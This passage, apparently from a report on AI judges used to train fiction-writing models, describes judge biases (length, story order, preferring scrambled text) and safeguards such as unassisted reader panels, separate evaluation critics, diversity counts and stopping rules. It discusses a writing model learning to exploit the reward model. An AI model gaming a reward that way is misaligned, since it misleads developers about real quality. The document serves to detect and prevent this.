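Other behaviors changed more. When asked which story was "more creative", trained judges relied more on length, and both fully trained models were more swayed by the order of the stories than their untrained versions. They also stopped reliably preferring a story to the same words in random order, and one judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Every judge passed this check when asked which story was "better", so before using a critic in training, developers should run the check with the exact question they plan to ask.

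This is good evidence that a judge's taste doesn't automatically follow the writer's. But the experiment doesn't test the full training loop. The models went through ordinary training as assistants, and nobody trained the writers against these judges or updated the judges on ratings they had influenced.

### What human readers might change

None of these studies trained a writing model on ratings that readers gave after seeing AI critiques. Some of the reward models were trained on human preferences, and people rated some of the finished texts, but the scoring during training was automatic. The claim that assisted readers would pass a critic's bias on to a writing model is therefore an inference from these results and the evidence that AI suggestions can steer people.

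Readers could weaken the loop. Those who see a critic praise gibberish will presumably ignore the praise, and those who check quotations will reject some false remarks. They are less likely to notice that novels are becoming alike. One novel about a galactic empire doesn't seem repetitive until it is compared with many others, and a reader who spends nearly six hours on each book may judge only a few.

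### Safeguards and their warning signs

The most direct safeguard is to have a panel read novels from each version of the writing model in full, rate them without critiques, and never use those ratings to train any model. The warning sign is a gain that appears mainly in assisted ratings. Suppose assisted ratings rise from 6.0 to 7.4 between two versions, while unassisted ratings rise only from 6.0 to 6.2. With 100 ratings of each kind for each version and a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the margin of error on the 1.2-point difference between the two gains is about 0.7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

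Readers may also have learned from the critique to see real merits in the new novels. Some of the panel could check this by rereading the relevant passages without the critic's verdict. Collecting the 200 unassisted ratings takes about 1,150 hours of reading, so developers can do it only occasionally and need faster checks in between.

A cheaper check is to use separate critics for training and evaluation. The evaluation critic should not write remarks for the raters, choose training texts or propose penalties. If the training critic's scores keep rising while the evaluation critic's level off or fall, training has probably gone wrong. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence that training is going well, because strong models share many errors. Using several evaluation critics helps somewhat. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, all three AI judges detected the decline.

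Diversity measures can catch changes that can't be seen in any single text. Developers can give every version of the writing model the same varied prompts and count how many stories share a word, a plot device or a type of ending. If "galactic" appears in 2% of stories from one version and 40% from the next, the writing model has probably learned to produce something the reward model scores highly. For mysteries, developers might count how often each book repeats its main clue. They can also easily track average length and self-praise.

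Measures of variety are better for detecting problems than as training goals, because a writing model rewarded for variety alone could learn to produce nonsense. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make one model's stories less predictable, partly by adding randomness to its choice of words, and some of the stories stopped making sense. They rated eight pairs of stories themselves, and three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones.

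Developers should also set a stopping rule before training starts, because rising rewards may tempt them to continue. For example, they could stop if the evaluation critic's score falls below its best value by more than the margin of error at two checks in a row, or if a panel finds that only assisted ratings are improving. They would then return to the best earlier version. In Baldo and colleagues' story experiment, stopping at the peak would have kept 4.1 benchmark points that the model later lost. Developers should confirm their choice of version with new readers and new prompts, since the highest score may be partly due to chance.
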